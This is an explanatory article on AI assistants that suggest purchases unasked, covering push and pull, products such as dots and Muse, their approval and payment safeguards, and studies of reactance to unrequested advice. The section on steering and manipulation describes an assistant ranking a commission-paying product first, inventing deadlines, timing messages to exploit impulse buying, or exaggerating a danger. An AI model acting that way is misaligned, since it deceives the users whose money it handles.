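# Unsolicited AI suggestions about what to buy and what to do with money

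## What is the difference between push and pull when an AI gives buying advice?

Until recently, AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini gave buying advice only when someone asked for it, for example with a question about dishwashers or savings accounts. Since 2025, and on a large scale since September 2026, they have also brought up money without being asked. An assistant may write that the user's internet bill has gone up and another company charges less, or that a shop has cut the price of a television the user bought last month. A suggestion to buy, switch, save, borrow or invest is unsolicited if the user did not request it at that moment.

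Buying advice from an AI is usually called pull when the user asks for it and push when the system offers it unasked. A proactive assistant, an AI system that works between conversations and contacts the user on its own initiative, can push at any hour, but a program that only replies has to wait until someone opens a conversation.

Both definitions depend only on whether the AI or the buyer went first. In everyday talk, "push" can also imply that a seller is behind the message or that the buyer had little say, and it is easy to bring in those meanings without saying so.

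### Where the words come from

Marketers and computer scientists both use the terms "push" and "pull", but they classify advertising differently. In marketing, the terms describe how a product moves through wholesalers and retailers to shoppers. In Monash University's marketing dictionary, the entry *Push Strategy* defines push as promotion to those wholesalers and retailers, mainly by personal selling. *Pull Strategy* defines pull as promotion to end users, mainly by advertising, sales promotion and publicity. Shoppers who see the advertising are expected to ask for the product, which draws it through the chain. Kopp and Greyser (1987), in *Packaged Goods Marketing*, put heavy advertising and coupons under pull, and trade deals with retailers under push. Marketers would therefore call a television commercial for soap powder pull, even though no viewer requested it.

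Computer scientists use the terms differently. In *A Framework for Scalable Dissemination-Based Systems*, Franklin and Zdonik (1997) were concerned about web servers on election night, when millions of people keep reloading the same page of results. They defined pull as a transfer of information started by a user's request, and push as one the server starts before any specific request. The weaknesses they described apply surprisingly well to buying advice. With pull, people get only what they know to ask for, so they can miss something new. With push, the server has to predict what people need, and a poor prediction either wastes everyone's resources or leaves out an item somebody was waiting for. As one remedy, they proposed letting users give the server a profile of their interests. An assistant's memory of its user serves much the same purpose, except that the assistant may write the profile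 itself.

AI buying advice calls for the computer scientists' sense of the words, and in that sense the soap commercial is push.

### One washing machine, five cases

The line between push and pull was already blurry in the 1990s. *PUSH!* (Kelly and Wolf, 1997), an enthusiastic article in *Wired* magazine about the end of the web browser, described a "push-pull dial" with many settings and observed that few media sit at either end. A reader chooses when to open a magazine, but the author then steers, and the reader can flip past the advertisements along the way. Buying advice from an assistant also ranges between push and pull, and a single purchase, such as replacing a leaking eight-year-old washing machine, can pass through most of the settings.

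Buying advice can be an answer to a question. For example, a user writes that their machine leaks, that the gap under the counter is 60 centimetres wide and that their budget is $700, and asks what to get. The assistant names two models. It made choices along the way, such as which shops to search and which model to put first, but the user had already set the task. In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of systems that offer help unasked, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) exclude such choices from their definition of a proactive intervention. They do not count choosing the wording or search path for a user's request as taking over the initiative.

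**An extra product in the answer.** The same reply ends with a sentence recommending a new inlet hose and a five-year protection plan. Tang and colleagues' test is whether the request already entailed the addition. The hose arguably passes, since the machine will not run without one and the old hose may be the source of the leak. The protection plan is a separate product that nobody asked about. So a reply can shift from pull to push, even in the middle of a sentence.

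The maker of a third machine has paid for an advertisement next to the AI's reply. This is a sponsored suggestion, one that someone other than the user has paid to have shown. The user did open the conversation, and the advertisement matches the topic. On those grounds, Salesforce, which sells marketing software, counts paid advertisements in search results as pull marketing. That makes sense for the seller, because a customer who is already looking is very valuable. But calling the advertisement pull stretches the user's request, since the user asked which machine to buy and didn't ask to hear from this maker.

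A **standing instruction** is a request made once that lets the system act or send an alert later. For example, a user who finds both models too expensive types "tell me when the first one costs less than $600" and gets an alert three weeks later. The system initiates the message, but the user chose the product, the price and the trigger. Tang and colleagues compare this sort of alert to a timer, which also goes off on its own but which nobody would credit with initiative.

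Other standing instructions are less exact, and the looser the instruction, the closer the alert comes to push. In the same survey, the user's specification may determine the action completely, state only a loose objective, or be empty. "Keep an eye on what we spend on the house" is a loose objective, and an assistant that recommends a new washing machine because of it has chosen nearly everything itself.

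Two descriptions of one current product show how small the difference between push and pull can be. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a December 2026 announcement about the company's proactive assistants, promises that they "find ways to help before you ask". Its first household example is catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) uses the same example, but there the user first asks the assistant to keep watching the bill, even though the message on the screen could be identical in both cases.

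A user has never mentioned washing machines to their AI assistant, which can read the household's email. The assistant finds two repair invoices there and one morning writes that repairs have cost $310 this year, that a new machine is on sale for $620 until Sunday, and that it can place the order. This is pure push, because the assistant chose the subject, the timing and the product.

The five cases run roughly from pull to push, but the order in the middle is debatable, because two things vary at once. Riddle (1997), in *Library and academic interest in "push" technology?*, a message to a mailing list for librarians, had noticed the same trouble with the news services of the day. "Push", Riddle wrote, ran together several nearly independent matters, among them who starts the transfer and who selects the content. PointCast, the service that everybody cited as the model of push, in fact relied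 on the user's own computer to keep asking the server for updates. Applied to the washing machine, Riddle's two questions give this:

| Case | Who opens the exchange | Who selects the product |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a question | User | System, within the user's limits |
| Extra product in the answer | User | System |
| Advertisement beside the answer | User | Advertiser and system |
| Alert under an exact standing instruction | System, on the user's trigger | User |
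| Message out of nowhere | System | System |

The advertisement is closer to pull than the alert in terms of who opens the exchange, but further from it in terms of who selects the product. The second column, who selects the product, is probably the better guide to whether a suggestion will be welcome, since a person who has named a model and a price has already said what they want to hear about.

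### Who started, who benefits, who acts

"Push" and "pull" describe only who started the exchange. People tend to confuse this with who benefits from the suggestion and who carries it out.

An unsolicited suggestion can save the user money at a shop's expense. In another of OpenAI's examples, the assistant notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. OpenAI is describing its own product at its best, so the example isn't evidence of how often this happens.

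A seller can also pay for a suggestion that the user requested. The simplest arrangement is a commission, which the assistant's provider receives when the user completes a purchase. Commissions are older than AI assistants. Android Authority, the technology site that published Keverenge's article, displays a notice that its links may earn it a commission, and its readers chose to open the page. If an assistant's provider earned a share of the price on one of the two washing machines in the first case, the exchange would still be pull, because the user asked for the advice. The commission would not prove the advice bad. The machine that earns it may also be the better one, in which case buyer, seller and provider all gain. The user would want to know whether the payment changed which model came first.

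Tang and colleagues count an intervention as a proactive *service* only if its objective includes a benefit that the user endorses or that serves the shared task, which excludes a message written purely for the seller. That definition is reasonable for engineers who want to design helpful systems. It is less well suited to buying advice, where the benefit is what people dispute, and "push" has the advantage that it doesn't assume a benefit.

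To describe who acts, the same survey gives a system four modes. It can stay silent. It can ask, to learn a preference or get permission. It can assist, with information, a suggestion or a draft that the user is free to reject. Or it can act, by using tools, committing resources or changing something outside the conversation. The mode doesn't depend on who started the exchange. A system may give unrequested advice without taking any action, or it may carry out an explicit request from beginning to end without checking back. Google's "Buy for Me" feature is close to the second pattern because, according to Chen (2026) in *Google Buy for Me Lets Gemini Auto-Purchase*, it completes a purchase automatically once the user's price and brand conditions are met. The television refund, by contrast, has an approval step, where the assistant must stop and get the user's consent before it spends money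 or makes a commitment.

In Tang and colleagues' model, the system may guess what a user wants but not what the user has permitted. Permission is kept in a separate record that only a verified act of consent, change or withdrawal can alter. If a user has accepted ten suggestions in a row, the system has good reason to expect them to accept the eleventh, but those acceptances don't authorize it to make the purchase.

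The three questions can be answered separately in the washing machine example. An unsolicited message might come from an assistant whose provider earns nothing from the sale, and it might only make a suggestion. The answer to a user's question might come from an assistant that takes a commission and has already placed the order. Someone who objects to push itself would complain about the first and accept the second.

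### What assistants add to older recommendations

Software was pushing products long before chatbots could discuss them. A recommender system is software that picks items for a person, usually based on what that person and others did before. Online shops use such systems to suggest more products below the one a customer is viewing, and social media feeds use them to place products among the posts. Phones followed later. *Mobile Multimedia Recommendation in Smart Communities* (2013), a survey, noted that most mobile recommenders of the time still waited for a request. *A Graph-based Push Service Platform* (2016) described a "push-mode" system for an app store that, like a salesman, approaches people who have not opened the store in a while. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) explains that a system that considers only the immediate result will always send a notification, because the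 harm comes later, when people switch notifications off or learn to ignore them.

*Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* (2026) objects to calling reminders and content recommendations "proactive", because they work quite differently from systems that anticipate a person's goals and act on them. The difference is partly memory. According to *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (2026), the newer systems can keep context from one session to the next, infer preferences, spot gaps in how a user has framed a problem, and begin to help before the user has fully stated a request. The other part is access to private records. A shop's website has a record of what a customer looked at in that shop. An assistant that can read its user's email or bank data may find the repair invoices, the rent and the overdraft, and it can compare shops, answer objections and then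 place the order. It can also advise buying nothing, which a shop has little reason to let its own recommender do. People know that a shop is there to sell, so they may take the same suggestion differently when it comes from a program that also manages their calendar.

### Reactance, steering and manipulation

Reactance is the urge to restore one's freedom of choice when it feels threatened, sometimes by doing the opposite of what was advised. For example, a user considering a new washing machine might get an unsolicited message from an AI recommending one, feel hurried, and decide to keep the old machine for another year, even if the advice was good.

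Steering means shifting a user's choice toward an option that serves someone else's interest. It can happen without push, as when an assistant answers a direct question but lists one product first because that product pays a commission. Steering can also be open, as when a clearly labelled advertisement tries to influence the user's choice.

Manipulation is influence that works by hiding itself or exploiting a weakness, instead of giving the person reasons to weigh. The message "On sale until Sunday" gives a reason if it is true, but it is manipulation if the deadline is false or if the system waited to send it until late at night, when this user tends to buy on impulse. Steering and manipulation often occur together, but either can occur alone. For example, an assistant that exaggerated the danger of a flood to get a household to replace an unsafe machine would be manipulating its user without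 serving any outside interest.

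## Which AI assistants now suggest spending without being asked, and how do they do it?

As of December 2026, the two most prominent assistants that suggest purchases without being asked are Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, both released in September. The startup Instinct had one earlier. Anthropic followed with Duet in October, and the delivery company Gopuff has an assistant in its app that predicts a customer's next order. Muse and dots both read the accounts a user has connected, look for something worth mentioning, message the user about it, and generally ask before spending the user's money.

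### From ChatGPT agent to dots

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could visit websites using its own computer. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) includes a sample request to plan and buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four. That purchase is solicited, even if the agent does all the shopping, because the breakfast was the user's idea. Isa Fulford, who worked on the agent, said in Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that users still started every task, but that in future the agent should also do things "without you having to even ask".

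OpenAI first moved toward unprompted suggestions with ChatGPT Pulse, which came out in September 2025 and prepared a set of short updates for the user to read each morning. Pulse could also read the user's Gmail and Google Calendar in the background if the user turned on a setting called "Allow proactive activity", which was off by default. If it found a trip to a new city, it might suggest restaurants.

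Siegler (2026), an investor and blogger who has tested several of these products, credits the startup Instinct in *Profoundly Proactive* with starting the current wave of assistants, because it messaged users from the beginning to tell them what it could do for them.

On June 3, 2026, Gopuff added a shopping assistant named Go to its app, developed with Elon Musk's AI company xAI. According to PYMNTS's *Gopuff Adds AI Shopping Assistant That Predicts Next Grocery Order* (2026), Go fills a cart based on the customer's habits, so a returning customer can check out with a single tap. It also puts together a feed of products, based partly on trends on the social network X. In xAI's promotional video, one customer asks for her usual breakfast, another asks for gluten-free birthday cake ingredients, and a third orders food for a barbecue after Go mentions that the weather is 65 degrees and sunny.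 Only the barbecue order follows an unsolicited prompt, though the cart Go fills in advance is also a kind of unsolicited suggestion.

Muse followed on September 8 in the United States, with a free version and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) calls it an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". OpenAI launched dots on September 29, at first for Pro subscribers and some business customers. An assistant that keeps looking for ways to help uses computing power even when its user is asleep, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman gave the computing power that dots require as one reason for the limited launch (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026).

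On December 2, OpenAI extended dots to subscribers of its cheaper Plus plan and to Europe. In September, it had left dots off for large organizations on its Enterprise plan until an administrator enabled them. The December announcement describes dots as on by default for those organizations, though Ortiz gives January 13 as the date of that change.

Google's closest equivalents to dots still depend on a user's request. *When A Search Query Becomes A Standing Instruction* (Southern, 2026) compares dots with the monitoring feature in Google's AI Mode, which keeps working after a user has asked for something. Google's "Buy for Me" also needs a standing instruction, then makes the purchase without asking again. It therefore has more autonomy than dots in spending money but less in deciding what the user should spend it on.

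### From a receipt to a message

OpenAI's television refund example shows the process well, because the assistant must complete several separate steps before it can suggest anything.

The assistant first needs access to a record of the purchase, such as a receipt in the user's email or a payment on a bank statement. Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). OpenAI also lets ChatGPT users in the United States connect their financial accounts so that it can review their spending, balances and subscriptions. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes separate settings for when ChatGPT may read from a connected account and when it may act in it.

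Patrick Wardle, who co-founded a nonprofit that works on Apple device security, warned that attackers could exploit the access Muse needs and take over a user's "digital life". He advised people not to install Muse, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026).

The assistant also remembers what it has learned about the user. Muse keeps preferences from one session to the next, and OpenAI says that dots learn what matters to their users. Memory is of little use in the television example, where the receipt and the new price are enough. It is more useful when the assistant watches for apartments, another of OpenAI's examples, because the assistant has to know the user's budget and tastes.

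Next, the assistant has to check the price again while nobody is talking to it. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, explains that dots can review connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations. Each dot has its own computer and browser in a data center, so the user's phone doesn't need to be on. An event can also trigger a check. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes conversations that receive updates from an app, such as new messages in a Slack channel that the user has asked ChatGPT to monitor. This is a standing instruction, because the user has described what to follow.

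A background check is only useful if it gives the assistant a reason to write. For the television, the reason is the difference between what the user paid and what the shop now charges. Keverenge describes one of OpenAI's launch demonstrations, in which a dot works out that its user will work through dinner, checks the calendar, and suggests two food deliveries with their prices.

Muse's launch image includes a sample message prompted simply by a holiday: "Halloween is coming up. Want me to order costumes?" The message doesn't depend on knowing the user, so a costume shop could have sent it to its entire mailing list. It also leads to a new purchase, while the message about the television leads to a refund. Since both examples are promotional, it is unclear whether most messages people actually receive are more like the one about the refund or the one about costumes.

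Once the assistant has found an occasion, it has to choose what to propose or decide to leave the user alone. In the television example, the dot checks whether the shop matches lower prices before suggesting a refund, since the shop would otherwise refuse. The choice also depends on which shops the assistant can search. Go selects from what Gopuff sells, while a dot or Muse can in principle compare many shops. However, some shops block such agents. Amazon has denied Muse access to its website, so a user who relies on Muse may not hear about a better price there.

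Finally, the assistant delivers the suggestion either in a feed, which users see when they open it, or in a message sent at a time the assistant chooses. Muse uses both, and Siegler considers its feed clever but finds direct nudges "far more powerful". A dot can contact its user in ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. Go's cart and feed appear inside Gopuff's app, which people have usually opened to shop anyway, so they are a weaker push than a message about costumes in the middle of a working day.

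### What they may do alone

The companies' main safeguard is to treat reading (looking something up) differently from writing (changing something outside the conversation, for example by sending an email or placing an order). OpenAI says that dots use read-only tools for research they start on their own. A dot can therefore find the television's new price and read the shop's refund policy, but it can't submit the refund request until the user approves.

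Users can tighten these limits with Custom Rules, which block particular actions or require approval for them. Users must always do a few sensitive tasks themselves, such as changing a password. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before a dot acts. In an activity view, users can see what their dot is doing in the background and stop or redirect it.

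ChatGPT's scheduled tasks also pause when they reach an action that needs approval, according to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting plugins and apps in ChatGPT*. The page says only that sending a message or changing outside data "may" require approval, so where a task pauses depends on the permissions in force.

Meta built a separate system called Sentinel, which sits between Muse and the internet. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sentinel distinguishes read access from write access and grants permissions that expire. It lets low-risk tasks through but asks the user before anything consequential. Each user's agent and data are on an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer that other users' agents can't reach, and every action leaves a record.

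Sentinel allows some low-risk tasks without asking, but whether a purchase is low-risk depends on the household's finances. A $15 order of batteries that would be trivial for one household could push another into overdraft.

| Product | What it can do without asking | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Pulse | Read Gmail and Google Calendar, suggest | Switch on the access first |
| dots | Read connected apps, research, suggest | Approve each purchase and the use of saved logins |
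| Muse | Read, suggest, carry out low-risk tasks | Approve anything consequential |
| Gopuff's Go | Fill a cart and a feed | Tap once to check out |
| Google's "Buy for Me" | Buy when the conditions are met | Set the price and brand beforehand |

These limits mostly concern actions, and a suggestion hardly counts as one because it changes nothing in the user's bank account or on a shop's website. The assistant can therefore send it without approval. The read-only limit wouldn't prevent a dot from recommending a new television every morning, though a dot that follows its rules can't buy one on its own.

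Permissions also don't ensure that the assistant's work is correct. ShellBench, a test of AI agents, used more than ten million anonymized real interactions to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on everyday tasks. Even the most advanced models failed more than a third of the time, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI把主动型个人助理Dots推向ChatGPT Plus用户，可盯账单降价并在授权后付款* (2026). A user who has to approve an order may notice that the assistant picked the wrong size, but is much less likely to notice that it overlooked a cheaper shop.

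### From approval to payment

At launch, dots could prepare an order, but OpenAI had no payment system of its own for them. It added one on November 13 with ChatGPT Wallet, which it developed with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Pro subscribers in the United States got access first, and eligible Plus subscribers there followed in December.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, explains how a purchase works. The user adds a card once. When the dot has an order ready, the user sees the items, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. This creates a record of what the user allowed the dot to buy. The card network then issues a payment token, a stand-in for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date. The shop charges the token, so neither the shop nor the dot sees the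 real card details. Users keep their card's rewards and dispute protection, for example if an item is defective.

Muse pays through Link, a Stripe payment service that has its own purchase protections. Meta says it also stores passwords and card details where Muse can't see them. Both companies have put a lot of work into preventing an assistant, or a thief who takes control of it, from using a card freely.

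OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents the security check on every purchase as a main feature, but the company doesn't plan to require it for every purchase indefinitely. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, also describes the goal as giving the agents more control. A user might then allow a dot to spend up to $200 a month on groceries. Each purchase would follow a standing instruction, but a loose one, since the dot would choose the products, shops and days.

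United Airlines announced in November that it would block AI agents from booking tickets, and Amazon doesn't let them buy on its site. Other websites block them by accident, and fraud detection systems can mistake an agent's legitimate purchase for one made with a stolen card. OpenAI has published a guide to help businesses let its agents through. For now, OpenAI takes no share of what its agents spend.

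An approval step protects people against purchases they didn't agree to, but it comes late. By the time the user sees the total, the assistant has already raised the subject, picked the product and filled in the order, so the user only has to say yes or no. Gopuff's co-founder Yakir Gola regards that as progress. He thinks the greatest friction left in commerce is that customers have to think, decide and remember what they need. That description fits running out of milk, but if the assistant suggests a barbecue that nobody had planned, the customer needs to think about whether they want one.

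### Why companies want assistants to start the conversation

The companies build proactive assistants mainly because many people don't know what to do with one that waits for a request. Siegler calls this the "blank page" problem. Some new users open the app with no idea where to begin. Others come to try one task a friend told them about, and then have no reason to return. Because these assistants accept almost any request, people may also feel overwhelmed and ask for nothing. A message pointing out that their internet bill has gone up saves them from having to think of a request, and it brings them back to the app.

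Users also have good reason to want an assistant that takes the initiative, because of the weakness Franklin and Zdonik saw in pull. Few people check the prices of things they have already bought, so hardly anyone would know to ask for a refund when the price of their television drops. A system that only answers questions wouldn't help them. The argument is weaker for Halloween costumes, since parents already know Halloween is coming, though some may be glad of the reminder.

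But Siegler, who is enthusiastic about proactive assistants, warns that people will switch them off if they become annoying, or if their suggestions are "creepy" because they reveal how much the assistant knows. An assistant can become less annoying by writing less often, but to seem less creepy it may have to ignore some of what it has read, even when using it would have led to a better suggestion.

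Companies also have to persuade people to connect their accounts. Siegler was surprised that Google had not launched such an assistant first, since it already has many people's email and calendars.

Early reviewers mostly like the messages they get. Siegler thinks both Muse and dots strike the right balance and is impressed by their messages nearly every day. Ortiz, a reporter who had been one of the "biggest skeptics" of AI agents, set up a dot on a whim and began to receive notifications without entering anything else. Ortiz said their observations "honestly amazed me". ABC News found social media users who said Muse had helped them cancel forgotten subscriptions or had negotiated a lower internet bill.

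These impressions come from a few people, two of whom write about technology for a living, and they barely concern unsolicited offers to buy something. The messages Siegler singles out are a reminder to answer an email before a deadline and a search that turned up related emails. The users in the ABC News report were saving money, and they may well have asked Muse to help them do it. Someone grateful for a reminder about an email could feel differently about an offer to order costumes, because the costumes cost money.

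## Why do people resist advice they did not request?

People can resist unrequested advice because it seems to take a choice away from them. The evidence for this is strongest when the advice contradicts a preference they already have, and some people then choose the opposite of what the adviser recommended. Researchers have also suggested that unrequested advice makes people feel incompetent, makes them suspect that someone wants to sell them something, interrupts them, or shows how closely the adviser has been watching them. Most experiments can test only one or two of these explanations, and participants spent their own money in only a few.

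### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a user has nearly settled on a washing machine when their AI assistant tells them, unasked, to get a different one. According to the psychologist Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance, people find an option more attractive when their freedom to choose it is threatened. They also think less of whoever is restricting them, and they often become more confident in their choice. Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004), in *Reactance to Recommendations*, report that Brehm found stronger reactance when people liked the option more and when they took the restriction personally. For example, an order from a boss provokes more reactance than a shop running out of an ice cream flavour. The user is therefore likely to stick with the machine they had picked, especially if they really like it.

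Brehm thought that even advice people agree with could have this effect. In one of his examples, Mr. Smith usually plays golf on Sunday afternoons but sometimes putters in his workshop. One Sunday, Mrs. Smith tells him that he has to play golf because she needs him out of the house, and he then wants to be in his workshop instead.

Unrequested help can also imply that a person can't manage alone. Psychologists call this self-threat, a challenge to one's view of oneself as good or capable. If self-threat causes this resistance, people would resist most in tasks they take pride in, and when the helper is better at the task than they are. A suggestion about washing machines would then meet little resistance unless the user takes pride in knowing about appliances.

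The marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright argued in 1994 that people learn over their lives how persuasion works, and use this "persuasion knowledge" to protect themselves when they recognize an attempt to persuade them. On this account, users resist unsolicited advice because they think the assistant is trying to sell them something. They would be less wary if they were sure that nobody profited from the sale, and they would also be wary of advice they requested if they suspected that a commission had influenced it.

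An interruption takes attention even when the message is useful. If people resist unrequested advice because it interrupts them, timing should matter more than content, and people should ignore or mute the assistant rather than buy the opposite of what it recommends. But interruption may also cause reactance, rather than being only an alternative explanation for resistance. *Artificial intelligence and the new forms of interaction* (Pizzi, Scarpi and Pantano, 2021) cites a 2002 study by Edwards, Li and Lee in which people disregarded pop-up advertisements that had provoked reactance.

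Finally, a suggestion can reveal what the assistant has read. This should cause the most unease when the suggestion is accurate and personal, and none when it could have gone to anyone, like a message about Halloween costumes. Pizzi and colleagues also cite a 2008 study by White and colleagues in which personalized emails backfired.

| Explanation | Resistance should be strongest when | Resistance should weaken when |
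|---|---|---|
| Reactance | The advice contradicts a preference and the choice is really the user's | The user feels free to refuse |
| Self-threat | The task matters to the user's self-image and the AI is better at it | The task is trivial |
| Suspicion of a selling motive | Someone profits from the sale | The adviser has nothing to gain |
| Cost of interruption | The user is busy | The message waits for a pause |
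| Unease at being watched | The suggestion draws on private information | The same message could go to anyone |

### Granola bars and small cars

Fitzsimons and Lehmann tested reactance in four experiments with students at the University of Pennsylvania. They were interested in software that recommends products online, but the students read the advice on paper, and it came from magazines or an ordinary shopper.

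In the first experiment, 130 students compared four recipes for a new granola bar, which differed mainly in taste and calories. Bar C scored 9 out of 10 for taste and had 220 calories, so it was clearly better than bar B, which scored 8 and had 365. Bar A was less tasty than C but had only 125 calories, and it was tastier and lower in calories than bar D. That left A and C as the sensible choices, and 124 students picked one of them. Before choosing, each student read a recommendation for or against either B or C, which came from *Health and Fitness* magazine or from someone who had taken part in a shopping-mall taste test.

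When the magazine recommended C, 71% of the students chose it, compared with 93% when the magazine strongly recommended against it. Recommending the inferior bar B also backfired, since 87% then chose C, compared with 71% when the magazine advised against B. The shopper's opinion made no significant difference. If the magazine's odd recommendations had only made the students think it was unreliable, about as many should have chosen C as did after hearing from the shopper, which was between 59% and 69%.

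The second experiment tested Brehm's idea that people must have a freedom before they can defend it. All 90 students read the magazine's opinion of bar C. Some had learned that they might receive samples of the bar they chose, and others that they might receive a bar picked at random. When the magazine advised against C, 95% of the students whose choice counted picked it anyway, but only 44% of the others did.

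For the last two experiments, the researchers measured how prone each student was to reactance, using a questionnaire of 11 statements such as "I become angry when my freedom of choice is restricted". One experiment used the granola bars again, this time stating that the magazine had tasted them. The other used three small cars and advice from *Car and Driver* magazine.

| Experiment | Group | Chose the attractive option after advice for it | Chose it after advice against it |
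|---|---|---|---|
| Granola bars, 130 students | Advice from the magazine | 71% | 93% |
| Granola bars, 90 students | Own choice counted | 65% | 95% |
| | Random bar | 75% | 44% |
| Granola bars, 119 students | More prone to reactance | 53% | 79% |
| | Less prone | 63% | 36% |
| Cars, 99 students | More prone to reactance | 47% | 92% |
| | Less prone | 53% | about 52% |

The groups were small, about 16 students each in the first experiment, so the percentages are imprecise. But the pattern is consistent, and it favours reactance over most of the other explanations. The magazines had no obvious stake in the choice and no information about the students, and their advice was part of the booklet, so it interrupted nobody.

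Self-threat is harder to exclude as an explanation. Only the expert's advice provoked the students, and an expert's disagreement may also make people feel foolish. But it should do so whether they expect to get the granola bar they chose or a random one. The students who expected a random bar mostly went along with the magazine, which suggests that the others were defending their freedom to choose.

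Every student in the experiments received advice and none had asked for it, so the paper did not compare the "unsolicited advice" in its subtitle with requested advice. The experiments show that people may rebel against an expert who contradicts them, but not that they would have listened if they had asked first. The researchers also inferred the students' preferences from earlier tests instead of asking, and the students had only just formed those preferences. Fitzsimons and Lehmann expected stronger reactions to advice against products people had already used and liked. They were less sure that people would rebel against advice given before they had an opinion.

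This matters for AI assistants because many of their suggestions don't contradict a preference the user already holds. A user whose television has dropped in price probably has no attachment to the $300 they overpaid, but one who has spent a week choosing a washing machine is much more like the students.

### A chat window that opens by itself

In an experiment from the University of Bologna, Pizzi and colleagues compared chat assistants that started the conversation and ones that waited for the user to start it. They showed 400 people mock-up websites with 15 real offers from real brands. In July 2018, half imagined a long stay in Italy and chose a mobile phone plan. In August 2019, the other half chose a rental car for an Italian holiday. Some people found a chat window already open with the message "How can I help you?", while others had to click to open it. The assistant either looked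 human or did not. It filtered the offers by the criteria people gave it, so it never argued for a particular product.

After choosing, people rated how far the recommendations restricted their choice, a measure of reactance, on a seven-point scale. Who started the chat had no significant effect by itself for phone plans (p = 0.79) or cars (p = 0.10). An assistant that did not look human raised reactance by about 0.6 points in the phone study and 0.5 in the car study. Reactance was highest when such an assistant started the chat, and lowest when people started a chat with a human-like one. This interaction between the assistant's appearance and who started the chat was only just statistically significant in both studies (p = 0.047 and p = 0.044), so it needs more testing.

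The car study also included people who saw no assistant. Their reactance averaged 3.7, compared with 2.9 for people who had opened a chat with a human-like assistant. An assistant may therefore leave people feeling freer than they would facing 15 offers alone.

Reactance did not lower satisfaction along the route the researchers traced, and in fact raised it very slightly. In their model, people who feel more reactance find the choice harder, which makes them more certain of it. They then think they have chosen well, and so are more satisfied. Multiplying the strengths of these links gives the effect of one extra point of reactance:

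- **Phone plans:** 0.677 × 0.271 × 0.236 × 0.570 ≈ 0.025 points of satisfaction
- **Rental cars:** 0.296 × 0.603 × 0.557 × 0.403 ≈ 0.040 points of satisfaction

These gains are only a few hundredths of a point on a seven-point scale. That is weak support for what Pizzi and colleagues tell managers, which is that an assistant leads to higher satisfaction if it doesn't look human and opens automatically. The data also can't establish the order of the links, because people answered all the questions together after they had chosen. It is odd that greater difficulty went with greater certainty, since one of the statements used to measure difficulty was "I am likely to regret my decision". Reactance might still have reduced satisfaction in other ways. The paper gives only squared correlations between the two, which don't show whether the overall relationship was positive or negative.

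When the magazine advised against the better bar, Fitzsimons and Lehmann's students rated their satisfaction with the decision at 5.5 out of 10 if they expected to get the bar they chose, and 6.9 if they expected a random one. The first group was also much more confident of having chosen correctly, so the two papers agree that people can feel surer after a harder decision. The papers probably differ on satisfaction because the magazine contradicted people, while the chatbot only offered to help. The Bologna result gives reason to doubt that people mind an assistant speaking first if it then does what they ask.

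### A voice assistant comments on dinner

Dubiel, Leiva and colleagues (2024), in *Hey Genie, You Got Me Thinking about My Menu Choices!*, studied an assistant that criticized people's choices. In a laboratory at the University of Luxembourg, 30 students and staff ordered three meals by voice from an assistant called Food Genie. Each meal had three courses, with a choice of two dishes for each. A researcher secretly selected the assistant's replies.

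Food Genie took the first order without comment. In another round, right after the person chose one of the dishes, it said the dish was high in cholesterol and asked whether they wanted to reconsider. In the remaining round, it waited until the person had chosen all three courses, then asked whether they wanted feedback on one of them. Everyone said yes, and it told them the dish was high in salt.

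In that last round, the assistant raised the subject and asked permission to give feedback. The researchers call this feedback "solicited", but nobody in the experiment asked for nutritional advice on their own initiative.

Participants rated Food Genie's appropriateness on an 11-point scale. It scored one point lower when it commented without permission than when it made no comment (p = 0.015). It scored 0.7 points lower when it commented with permission, but that drop was not statistically significant. The difference between the two kinds of comment was not significant either, so the ratings alone don't show that asking permission helps. In interviews afterwards, however, eleven people preferred the version that asked first, nine saw no difference, and nobody preferred the version that commented without permission.

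People listened to the menu again and reconsidered their dishes more often after either kind of comment than after none. They took about two-thirds of a second longer to answer when the comment came without permission. They found the assistant more persuasive when it gave feedback, but their trust in it did not change significantly. So people can find a comment inappropriate and still take it seriously, unlike the students who did the opposite of what the magazine advised.

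The interviews hint at several explanations. One participant responded, "Who are you to be telling me that?", which could express either reactance or hurt pride. Eight people felt judged. Another was suspicious because they did not know how the system worked. Others complained about the timing but disagreed about when the comment should have come. Some wanted it immediately, and one thought the feedback at the end sounded like an afterthought. A selling motive is unlikely to have caused these complaints, since a warning about cholesterol doesn't sell anything.

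Dubiel and colleagues also measured how prone people were to reactance, using the same kind of 11-item questionnaire as Fitzsimons and Lehmann. This proneness made no detectable difference, though 30 people may be too few to show one. The experiment also can't separate the effect of asking permission from the effect of timing, because the assistant asked permission only at the end of the order. The round without comments always came first, so people may have rated it differently because the assistant was new to them.

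### Help with a presentation

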